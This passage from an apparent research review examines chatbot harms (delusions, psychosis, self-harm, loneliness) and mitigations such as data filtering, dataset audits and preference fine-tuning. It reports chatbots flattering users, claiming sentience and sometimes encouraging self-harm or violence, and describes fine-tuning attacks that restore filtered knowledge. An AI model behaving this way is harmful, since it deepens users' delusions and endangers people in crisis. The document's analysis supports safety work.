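Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, applied the codes to all the messages. On 560 messages that the researchers also coded, it agreed with the human majority 78% of the time. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.57 between Gemini and the humans and 0.61 among the humans, which is moderate. Kappa was only 0.08 for the code on chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, so results that depend on that code deserve little weight. Two researchers checked every message that Gemini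 had marked as containing suicidal or violent thoughts. They kept 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked as violent.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, or more than 80% according to another passage in the paper. The chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. All 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and at least 15 expressed romantic interest in it. About half had developed baseless scientific theories, such as schemes for travelling faster than light.

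After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. Responses to violent thoughts were worse. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One passage gives 17% for encouragement, possibly by confusion with the other figure.)

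The overall sycophancy figure is harder to interpret. It includes messages that sum up what the user has said, as a good listener would, and these made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. More importantly, the researchers had no logs from unharmed users. GPT-4o may have flattered nearly everyone, in which case flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded. Moore and colleagues therefore say that their codes describe the cases and can't be used to detect new ones.

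They also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have both talked longer and brought up romance. A third possible explanation is that safeguards weaken in long chats.

This sample can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users. People entered it because they had been harmed, and the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions. The same 19 people could have come forward whether a hundred users or a million had developed delusions. The study also can't show that the chatbot caused the delusions, but it does show the order of events, which incident reports often leave out. One participant, for instance, began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version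 of one of the characters. That order makes it plausible that the chatbot contributed, but an illness could also have been starting for other reasons.

### Psychosis in hospital records

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, drew on the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. They searched the notes of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder for AI-related words, and two raters then judged what part the AI had played. Chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total, which includes patients without a psychotic disorder.

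Staff write about chatbots only if they ask about them or the patient brings them up, so the true number is probably higher. Bergson and colleagues say that their percentage converges with figures from OpenAI, which found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The comparison is weak because one figure counts patients over three years and the others count users in a week and individual messages. The similarity between 0.013% and 0.01% looks like a coincidence. Applied to the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in October 2025, OpenAI's 0.07% would mean 560,000 people a week, but many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT.

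Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients with psychosis who had used chatbots for ordinary things like recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. The difference could also arise because doctors ask more about recent habits when somebody first becomes psychotic. The raters judged from case notes that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only 3. Bergson and colleagues could not check what would have happened without the chatbot.

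They also note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o, a model with documented sycophancy, but that their study design can't establish causation. Over half of the study period came after that release, and many more people were using chatbots by then, so most cases would likely date from that period whatever the model was like.

In individual cases, a chatbot's effect can be hard to separate from other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with drug-induced psychosis, whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a man of 19 who believed that online media were sending him coded messages before he began to spend most evenings with an AI.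 In both cases the chatbot may have made things worse or delayed recovery, but it didn't start the illness. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August 2026, concludes that the reports so far can suggest mechanisms, such as sycophantic answers that reinforce a delusion, but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

A trial is unlikely to settle whether generative AI use can cause psychosis. No ethics board would let researchers try to induce psychosis, and it is too rare to be likely to appear in a trial designed for another purpose. If 28 in 215,712 people were affected, we would expect about 0.13 cases in a trial with 1,000 participants. Trials of extended use have instead measured milder and more common outcomes, such as loneliness.

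### Four weeks with nine versions of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation: anything the person liked, a daily personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a daily impersonal topic such as how history shaped technology.

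All participants used GPT-4o. The two voice versions had different system prompts, one making the chatbot more professional and the other more expressive. The trial therefore compared deployment choices and did not test the effects of different training.

The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which means compulsive use that damages other parts of life. After controlling for time spent on ChatGPT, users of both voices had slightly better outcomes than text users. Those with the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower on emotional dependence and 0.03 lower on loneliness than text users. These figures appear to be in scale points. If so, the differences are tiny, since dependence is scored from 1 to 5 and loneliness from 1 to 4. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier (0.03) and slightly less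 dependent (0.06) than those who had open conversations.

Holding time equal makes even these comparisons less reliable. The voices led people to talk longer, about 5.6 minutes a day for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging one, against 4.4 for text. Someone who spends six minutes a day on text is therefore unusually keen, but someone who spends that long with the engaging voice is typical. Matching them on time compares different sorts of people, which random assignment was meant to prevent.

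The amount of use was more clearly associated with bad outcomes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and had higher dependence and problematic use, after adjustment for their starting levels. The advantages of the voices also faded among heavy users, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Someone whose friends moved away in the second week, for example, might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

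The trial by Fang and colleagues also can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall, because it had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both. They didn't measure dependence and problematic use until participants had been chatting for a week, so the results leave out any change during that week.

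One result casts doubt on grading transcripts as a way to judge safety. According to automatic classifiers, the text version behaved best. It gave empathetic answers in 47% of messages, against 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one, and it reminded users more often of the value of human contact. It ignored users' boundaries in 3% of messages, against 14% for the engaging voice. A safety test based on these scores would have favoured text, yet when time spent was held equal, its users reported more dependence and more problematic use. These differences in outcome were small and have the weakness described above, but they give no sign that better-behaved transcripts led to better outcomes.

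A companion paper by Phang and colleagues, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), presents this trial alongside an automated analysis of real conversations. It also explains the classifiers and the estimates of time spent that Fang and colleagues used. Real conversations can show how people use ChatGPT outside an experiment, but like the Claude logs they lack a comparison group, so they can't resolve what the trial left uncertain about heavy use.

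### Trials that compare using a chatbot with something else

Two other randomised trials from 2025, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues, studied the psychological effects of sustained conversations with AI. Neither found discernible long-term benefits to well-being or social health, according to Sharma and colleagues. Luettgau and colleagues state in their title that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that it doesn't improve their well-being. These results count against the claim that chatbots are good for people, but they don't show that chatbots harm them.

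*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Compared with the games, the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This design can show cause because the groups differed only in the activity the researchers assigned them. However, with 183 people, the trial could easily have missed a small effect, and three weeks with an assigned companion may not resemble years with one that a person has chosen.

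The best evidence that everyday use does some harm comes from trials in which people stop using chatbots. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. They included the one-day period so that everyone in both groups had agreed to abstain and had some experience of it.

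Loneliness fell more in the group that gave up AI for 14 days, by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The group also saw more people face to face and felt more supported. Mood, broader well-being and working hours didn't change significantly. When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of the group described improvements, and about as many noticed little or no change. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

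Because participants were randomly assigned, this trial can show cause, at least for the average effect of two weeks without AI, but the evidence is fairly thin. The loneliness result has a p value of 0.028, so a difference this large would be unusual if giving up AI had no effect. However, Zhao and colleagues separately predicted effects on loneliness and mood before the trial and didn't correct for testing both. A simple correction would raise the value to 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so expecting to feel better may have influenced the answers of those who gave up AI for two weeks. The difference remained two weeks after the trial ended, but only 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the one-day group answered that survey, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

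The trial also casts some doubt on the link between heavy use and loneliness that Fang and colleagues found. If time with a chatbot makes people lonely, the heaviest users should benefit most from stopping, but daily time made no difference to the effect in this trial, although people who had had their accounts longer benefited more. Perhaps the heavy users in the earlier trial were lonely for other reasons. This is only a guess, because the two trials differ in many ways, including whether people came to ChatGPT to work or to talk.

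In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. The loneliness therefore probably didn't come from bad advice or flattery. A correct answer about a tax form, for example, may still replace a phone call to a sister who knows about tax. A developer wouldn't find this harm by grading answers, and it's hard to see which training data they could remove to prevent it.

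## Auditing and filtering the training data

Some harms begin with material in the training data, which can include stolen photographs, private medical letters or papers on making viruses more infectious. A developer who finds this material in an audit can filter it out before training.

Filtering works best at keeping specialised factual knowledge out of a model. It works less well at stopping an image model from drawing particular things, and it has mostly failed to prevent conversational habits such as agreeing with the user.

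### Searching 5.8 billion links for illegal images

The best-known audit is of LAION-5B, a public dataset that the German non-profit LAION built from the web archive Common Crawl. It has about 5.8 billion entries, each with a link to an image, a caption and automatic estimates, such as how likely the image is to be explicit. The images stay on their original websites, so developers have to download them before training. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B.

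Google had earlier audited a LAION dataset used for its image generator, Imagen. The audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and Google decided in 2022 not to make the model public, as Fortune (2023) reported. The effect of an audit depends on what the developer does next, because the audit itself doesn't remove any data.

Some people who worked with LAION-5B suspected that it contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but nobody had measured how much. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory tried to measure it in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He couldn't inspect a random sample, because such images are rare and the law doesn't let researchers search for them. In an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), he explains how he combined several methods without viewing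 any of the images.

| Step | What Thiel did | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Chose entries whose captions or scores suggested explicit content | Misses illegal images with innocent captions and low scores |
| Matching | Compared images with lists of known abuse images | Misses images that nobody has reported |
| Similarity search | Used confirmed matches to find related entries | Yields many false leads |
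| Classifier | Scored images that were on no list | Makes mistakes in both directions |
| Outside verification | Sent candidates to a Canadian child-protection centre that may legally view them | Takes time, and some images remain ambiguous |
| Tracing sources | Used the links to see which websites the images came from | About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked |

Matching relies on fingerprints, or hashes, which are numbers that software computes from a file. An exact fingerprint changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. Thiel mostly used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service whose fingerprints still match after small changes to an image. Similarity search then supplied more images to check. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 matches in one part of the dataset led to 2,773 further results. The Stanford Internet Observatory's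 *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the abuse images came from sources including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. A developer therefore couldn't have avoided them by leaving out a few obscure websites.

The audit found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images, about one in every 5.8 million entries. Thiel had a "gut feeling" that the true number was two to five times higher. Dead links were one reason, since a model may have learned from images that are no longer online.

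LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) checked the dataset against 16.2 million fingerprints and links from two child-protection organisations, along with others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, leaving about 5.5 billion entries. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and thinks more than half of these links were already dead. But the bound covers only images that the organisations knew about by July 2024, because an unreported image has no fingerprint to match.

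To reduce that risk, LAION also deleted about 65 million entries with suspicious captions and very high scores for explicit content, and about 176 million in a stricter version. Thiel had worried that anyone who compared the old dataset with a cleaned one would get a directory of abuse images. The wider deletion makes this harder, because comparing the old dataset with Re-LAION-5B turns up the 2,236 links mixed in with millions of harmless ones.

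LAION relied on its own filters when it built the dataset. Thiel says that LAION could have excluded every known abuse image by working with a child-safety organisation from the start. LAION disagrees with Thiel about the size of the problem, but it now recommends that others work with such an organisation from the start.

### Harms that end with the file

Removing a file from a dataset can end some harms without any change to the product's design. Developers who use the cleaned dataset no longer download and store those images of abused children. LAION also removed links to 399 images after Human Rights Watch reported that they might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of the images but removed all the links as a precaution.

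Lack of consent is harder to detect. Thiel came across many intimate pictures whose subjects had probably never wanted them online, but a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to its publication. To determine that, an auditor needs outside information, such as a complaint or a licence.

Cleaning a dataset also does not change models already trained on it. Soon after the audit, Thiel said he knew of no model that had been withdrawn because of it, although he thought most of the harm came from the models. Cleaning does not reliably stop a new model from producing the same kind of image either. Image models can combine elements from separate training images, so a model trained on pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none. Removing 2,236 links probably made little difference to this ability.

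An auditor of a text model's training data might find and remove a web page with the false claim that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. But the model could still give the woman on warfarin the wrong answer by generalising from true statements about people who don't take it. If she takes twice the correct limit of paracetamol, there is no faulty document to find. The seller of the fake cancer cure doesn't need a faulty document either, because a model can learn to write moving testimonials from those written by honest patients.

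Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it. He suspects that other generative models have similar problems to varying degrees, but outsiders can't check datasets that companies keep private.

### Training a model without dangerous biology

Filtering can also remove legal material that a developer doesn't want the model to learn from. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this by filtering out text containing biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, so they could attribute differences between the models to the missing data.

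Their filter has two stages. Software first checks each document against a blocklist of technical terms. Documents with fewer than two terms go straight into the training set, and about 92% did in the main phase of training. A small classifier then reads the rest and estimates whether they contain the unwanted knowledge. For instance, it should pass a lesson on washing hands that mentions pathogens but reject a paper on making a virus more transmissible. Because most documents never reach the classifier, it used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

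O'Brien and colleagues compared a strict filter, which removed every document the blocklist caught, with one that used the classifier in the last phase of training. In that phase, the strict filter removed 9.4% of documents and the other removed 5.0%, so the classifier kept almost half of the documents the blocklist caught.

The standard multiple-choice test for this knowledge can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four options gives a score of 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Outside biology, they showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

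The main advantage of filtering was that further training didn't easily undo it. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, the filtering remained effective for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly weakened the post-training safeguard used for comparison. This matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't take back a copy that someone has downloaded.

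O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 training steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could probably run many more. They think good material would be harder to obtain. The dataset and tests they borrowed had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering didn't help when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary before each one. The filtered models then answered well, because they had kept their general ability to read and reason. A chatbot that searches the web could find the missing information itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can search the web gains little from a chatbot that does it for them. That seems right when someone only needs to find a fact, but less so when they need help to understand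 it.

Adding a post-training safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, so the two measures complement each other, but no combination withstood every test. In a closed model, the ability to use supplied passages could even be useful, because a company could train the model without the knowledge and give trusted researchers a version connected to a specialist library.

These results come from multiple-choice tests of fairly small models that hadn't been turned into chatbots. They are good evidence that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model. Whether it would prevent an attack also depends on what else the attacker knows and can get.

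### Training against the removed documents

Filtering removes most of the unwanted material, but it doesn't discourage the model from learning the subject from whatever remains. Glarou and Jaggi of the Swiss university EPFL addressed this in *DETER* (2026) by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, DETER takes one step in the opposite direction on removed documents, which makes the model less likely to predict their next words.

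Researchers tested DETER on models with up to about a billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. To measure resistance to relearning, they trained each model further on medical papers until it predicted their wording as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, this took 0.10 million tokens for a model with filtering alone and 2.09 million for one with DETER, about 20 times as many. At the smallest size, DETER increased the number of tokens needed only threefold, so the method may become more useful as models grow.

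However, 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of a small shelf of books and only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Every method Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually failed. DETER's largest model also did somewhat worse on ordinary biology than the model with filtering alone, probably because the two subjects overlap.

Filtering alone lasted for 300 million tokens in the earlier study by O'Brien and colleagues and 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's, but the figures aren't comparable. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models and tested whether they could answer specialised questions. Glarou and Jaggi tested when a model could predict the text of medical papers, which it may learn to do partly by picking up their vocabulary and style.

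Medicine also shows why this approach suits few interaction harms. A chatbot that had learned no pharmacology wouldn't protect the woman on warfarin, because it might still answer her and would be less likely to be right. She needs a model that knows about the drug interaction and mentions it.

### Removing children from an image model's data

Because image models can combine concepts, some child-safety organisations want developers to remove all pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow such recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this filtering would work. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used a harmless substitute and checked whether models trained on filtered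 data could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses.

They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in images, captions or both. The best method for one dataset found 93.9% of its images of children, and the best for a second dataset found 92.4%. About 7% of the images in the first dataset showed children. At that share, a billion images would include 70 million of children. A detector that found 93.9% of them would miss about 4.3 million, and one that found 99% would still miss 700,000.

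The detector also wrongly flags images that don't show children. It flagged 27.2% of all the images in the first dataset. At that rate it would remove 272 million of the billion images, of which only about 66 million would show children. The developer would needlessly lose the other 206 million or so. Checking by hand might be more accurate, but it would be extremely expensive at this scale.

Creţu and colleagues then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering made pictures of the substitute only slightly harder to produce. They estimate that the filter missed at least 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset, evidently enough for the model to learn from. They conclude that current filtering offers limited protection when a model stays on its developer's servers and none when its parameters are public.

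A better detector would help only in the first of these cases. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers asked an existing image model for a cartoon character created after the model was trained. Ordinary requests never produced the character, but the protection failed once the researchers could alter the model.

This result is much weaker than the one for biology, probably because there is less to relearn. Specialised biology consists of many separate facts, and knowing one doesn't supply the rest. A child looks much like an adult, so a model that can draw people already has most of what it needs to draw a child.

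The comparison is limited because glasses are simpler to add to a picture than the material the filter is meant to prevent, and because the training sets were far smaller than commercial ones. Creţu and colleagues think larger datasets would weaken the protection, since the filter would miss more pictures of children. They also tested filtering alone, whereas a company that runs a closed model would normally combine it with other safeguards.

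### What filters remove by mistake

Removing images of children from the training data changed what the models drew even when the prompt didn't ask for a child. On one of the two datasets, models trained on filtered data were worse at drawing playgrounds. Filtering had probably left few pictures of playgrounds, because that dataset contained only images with human faces and most people in playgrounds are children. Mothers in the generated images looked older with both datasets, and with one of them women and mothers appeared more often as paintings or other stylised images.

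A standard measure of image quality did not capture most of these side effects because it averages over many subjects. Creţu and colleagues also tried detectors that wrongly flagged fewer images. These detectors corrected some of the side effects on one dataset but caused new ones on the other, including fewer recognisable playgrounds.

Text filters can have similar side effects on people who write in a minority dialect or about sensitive topics. Researchers have known about such problems at least since they began filtering "toxic" text (insults, slurs and other abuse). O'Brien and colleagues cite 2021 papers by Welbl, Dodge, Xu and their co-authors as evidence of cultural bias in this kind of moderation. A blocklist only matches words, so it can't distinguish a stranger's slur from the same word used as a friendly greeting within a community. It also can't distinguish pornography from an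 article advising gay teenagers if both contain the same sexual terms. A classifier can repeat the prejudices of the people who labelled its examples.

The average removal rate can also hide damage. Suppose that 1% of documents are in a minority dialect, and that a filter wrongly removes 30% of those and 3% of the rest. The developer would see a total loss of about 3.3%, despite the much larger loss of the dialect's text. The model might then misunderstand people who write in that dialect, including when they ask about a medicine. The developer would have to count removals separately for each dialect and topic to notice the uneven loss.

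Outsiders usually can't make that count. Anthropic's training summary gives no precise details of the filtering, and neither do the disclosures from other leading developers that O'Brien and colleagues cite.

### Why agreement is harder to filter than facts

Filtering out abusive text can also fail to make a model safer. Maini and colleagues, and separately another team, found that models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. Both teams suggested that a model may need to have seen such behaviour to avoid it.

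O'Brien and colleagues try to reconcile this with their own success by suggesting that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with anything from many kinds of text, because neither requires precise knowledge. They present this explanation as speculation, but newer experiments on sycophancy fit it well.

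In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues tested OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They asked it factual questions that it answered correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference fine-tuning and 32% of the time afterwards.

The model does not appear to have learned to give in from direct examples in the preference data. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model abandoning a right answer. Blank and colleagues also used a method that had traced other bad behaviour to particular examples. Removing up to 60,000 of the examples it identified, nearly a quarter of the data, had only a weak effect.

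The model's sycophancy depended on which models had written the answers in its training data. Each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. In about half of the data, a large model had written all the preferred answers and a small one all the rejected ones. The large model was far more likely to give in to users, and OLMo 3 apparently learned this from answers that looked harmless individually. Training on that half of the data produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the two models' roles lowered the rate to 0.6%. The swap isn't a practical remedy, since it rewards the answers of a much weaker model, but it shows that the choice of data can strongly affect sycophancy even when filtering can't.

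*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports the same difficulty. Few of its training examples looked sycophantic on their own, and filtering them didn't help. Penalizing the model during training whenever it relied on an internal pattern associated with sycophancy did work, and it left the data unchanged.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, are more hopeful about choosing better data. They found that most sycophancy in three open models was already present before preference fine-tuning, and they want developers to select data more carefully from pretraining onwards. They base this recommendation partly on how strongly each dataset activates a pattern linked to sycophancy, which they acknowledge doesn't prove that the dataset causes it. Blank and colleagues directly tested removing data and found little benefit, but they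 only removed preference data, so careful filtering at an earlier stage might still do better.

Adding documents has changed behaviour more clearly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and documents about badly behaved AI raised them. The effects weakened after later training but didn't disappear. This is good evidence that pretraining data shapes a model's conduct as well as its knowledge, although the scores don't show whether users would be safer.

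Harmful agreement is hard to remove from training data because agreement is usually appropriate. A model should agree when a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia but not when he says that his relatives are spying on him through the television, even though the words of agreement could be the same in both conversations. A developer who deleted every document in which someone agrees would also delete the examples of appropriate agreement.

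Attachment has the same problem, since the affectionate messages that may harm a lonely chatbot user are harmless in a novel or a letter between friends. Overreliance depends on whether the user checks the answer, so it doesn't require a distinctive kind of text. A developer might teach the model to suggest asking a pharmacist, but that would mean adding examples rather than removing documents.

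## What preference fine-tuning can teach a model to do

Preference fine-tuning can add examples to a model's training, which filtering can't do. If a developer wants a chatbot to calm a man who thinks his relatives are spying on him, they can collect similar conversations and reward the model for the better replies. The model can still agree with a user who correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

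Refusals come from the same sort of training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, respond with sympathy and steer the person towards help.

### From a written policy to a trained reply

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains how the company retrained ChatGPT's default model that autumn. It gives the example of a man who tells ChatGPT that aircraft hover over his house and steal his thoughts. Getting from his message to a changed model takes roughly five steps.

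1. The developer writes a policy. OpenAI's guides describe the signs of mania or delusion, for example, and which replies it does and doesn't want. Here the model should take the man's fear seriously without confirming that aircraft are after him. Outside clinicians review the definitions.
2. The developer gathers conversations to which the policy applies. Anthropic combines feedback from people with data that it generates from its own idea of Claude's character.
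3. Experts set the standard. Clinicians working with OpenAI wrote ideal replies to some prompts and rated replies from several models. They can't read every reply that a model writes during training, so another model usually takes over the grading.
4. The model writes several replies to the same message, the grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring replies more likely.
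5. The developer tests the old and new versions, ideally on conversations it kept out of training, and then monitors live use.

If the grader is a preference model, the difference between two replies' scores predicts how often a person would prefer one to the other. Say it gives 1.5 to a reply that tells the man nobody can steal his thoughts and suggests he see a doctor, and −0.5 to one that agrees about the aircraft. The difference is 2, and the usual formula, 1/(1 + e⁻²), predicts that a person would prefer the first reply 88% of the time. Developers usually also subtract a penalty when the model moves too far from its starting point, because otherwise it might produce odd text that scores well. Neither company says how many examples it used for crisis conversations or exactly how it calculated the rewards.

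Training has some advantages over safeguards a company adds later. A customer who builds an app on the API gets the trained behaviour without writing any instructions. Training can also change the content and tone of a reply, whereas a classifier can mostly just block it or add a banner. This matters because a flat refusal may be a poor answer to someone in distress. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", a method that teaches the model to help as far as it safely can, for instance by giving a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail.

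Training can also carry over to subjects that its examples don't cover. After Anthropic added training data on relationship advice for Claude Opus 4.7, the model's rate of sycophancy on that subject was half that of Opus 4.6, and the rate fell on other subjects too.

### OpenAI's October 2025 update

The cleanest before-and-after comparison is between the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

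| Subject | Replies that met the policy in an automated test, August to October | Undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Undesired replies in live traffic compared with August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer (677 replies) | 65% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer (630 replies) | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer (507 replies) | About 80% fewer |

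The automated results are the most impressive and probably the least reliable. OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score means that the model follows OpenAI's policy, whether or not the policy is right. The choice of test conversations can also exaggerate the gain. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports similar scores from language-model graders, says that the company built its tests around cases its existing models had handled badly.

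Suppose two versions of a model each give a bad reply in 10% of conversations, but in different ones. On a test containing only the older version's failures, the older version would score 0% and the newer one 100%, although neither is safer.

This can't easily explain the fall in live traffic, which OpenAI didn't select for difficulty. But besides improving the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It credits the 65% fall for self-harm to both the improved model and additional safeguards, and doesn't separate their effects.

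The clinicians found a smaller improvement. OpenAI said in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October version then cut the remaining poor replies by 65%, the total reduction from GPT-4o should be about 74%, but the clinicians found 39%. This may be because they rated especially hard conversations. They may also have objected to replies that OpenAI's graders accepted.

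I expect the clinicians' ratings are the most accurate measure of reply quality, but the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies, and some may have helped write the ideal replies. OpenAI doesn't say whether they knew which model had written each reply.

None of the three measurements covers what happened to the users afterwards.

### Later versions don't always keep the gains

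GPT-5.1 Instant replaced the October version within weeks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the share of acceptable replies on mental health fell from 94.4% to 88.3%, so unacceptable replies roughly doubled. The new version also did slightly worse on emotional reliance. It still did far better than the August version, and early measurements on live users showed a slight improvement on mental health, though with low statistical confidence.

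Scores from different documents don't form a single trend. The same August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in OpenAI's October addendum and 68.8% in the November one. OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change over time.

Anthropic's figures need the same caution. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic compared several Claude models without a system prompt, so the differences don't come from the instructions on claude.ai. On single messages that clearly signalled risk, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and the newer Opus 4.5 98.6%, which left little room for improvement. In longer conversations, Opus 4.1 scored 56% and Opus 4.5 scored 86%. That 30-point gain is about as large as the one the claude.ai prompt later produced in Anthropic's self-harm tests. Opus 4.5 also refused only 0.075% of harmless requests, so it didn't get its score by refusing everything.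 But the two models differ in more than their fine-tuning, and the post doesn't specify who graded the conversations.

Seven months later, Opus 5 scored only 69% without a system prompt in Anthropic's multi-turn test. Much of this may be due to a harder test, as Anthropic mentions in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with new adversarial behaviour. It found that Sonnet 5 performed about as well as earlier models on user well-being, so a newer model isn't necessarily better.

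### Why long conversations are harder

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates OpenAI's policy. The company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows.

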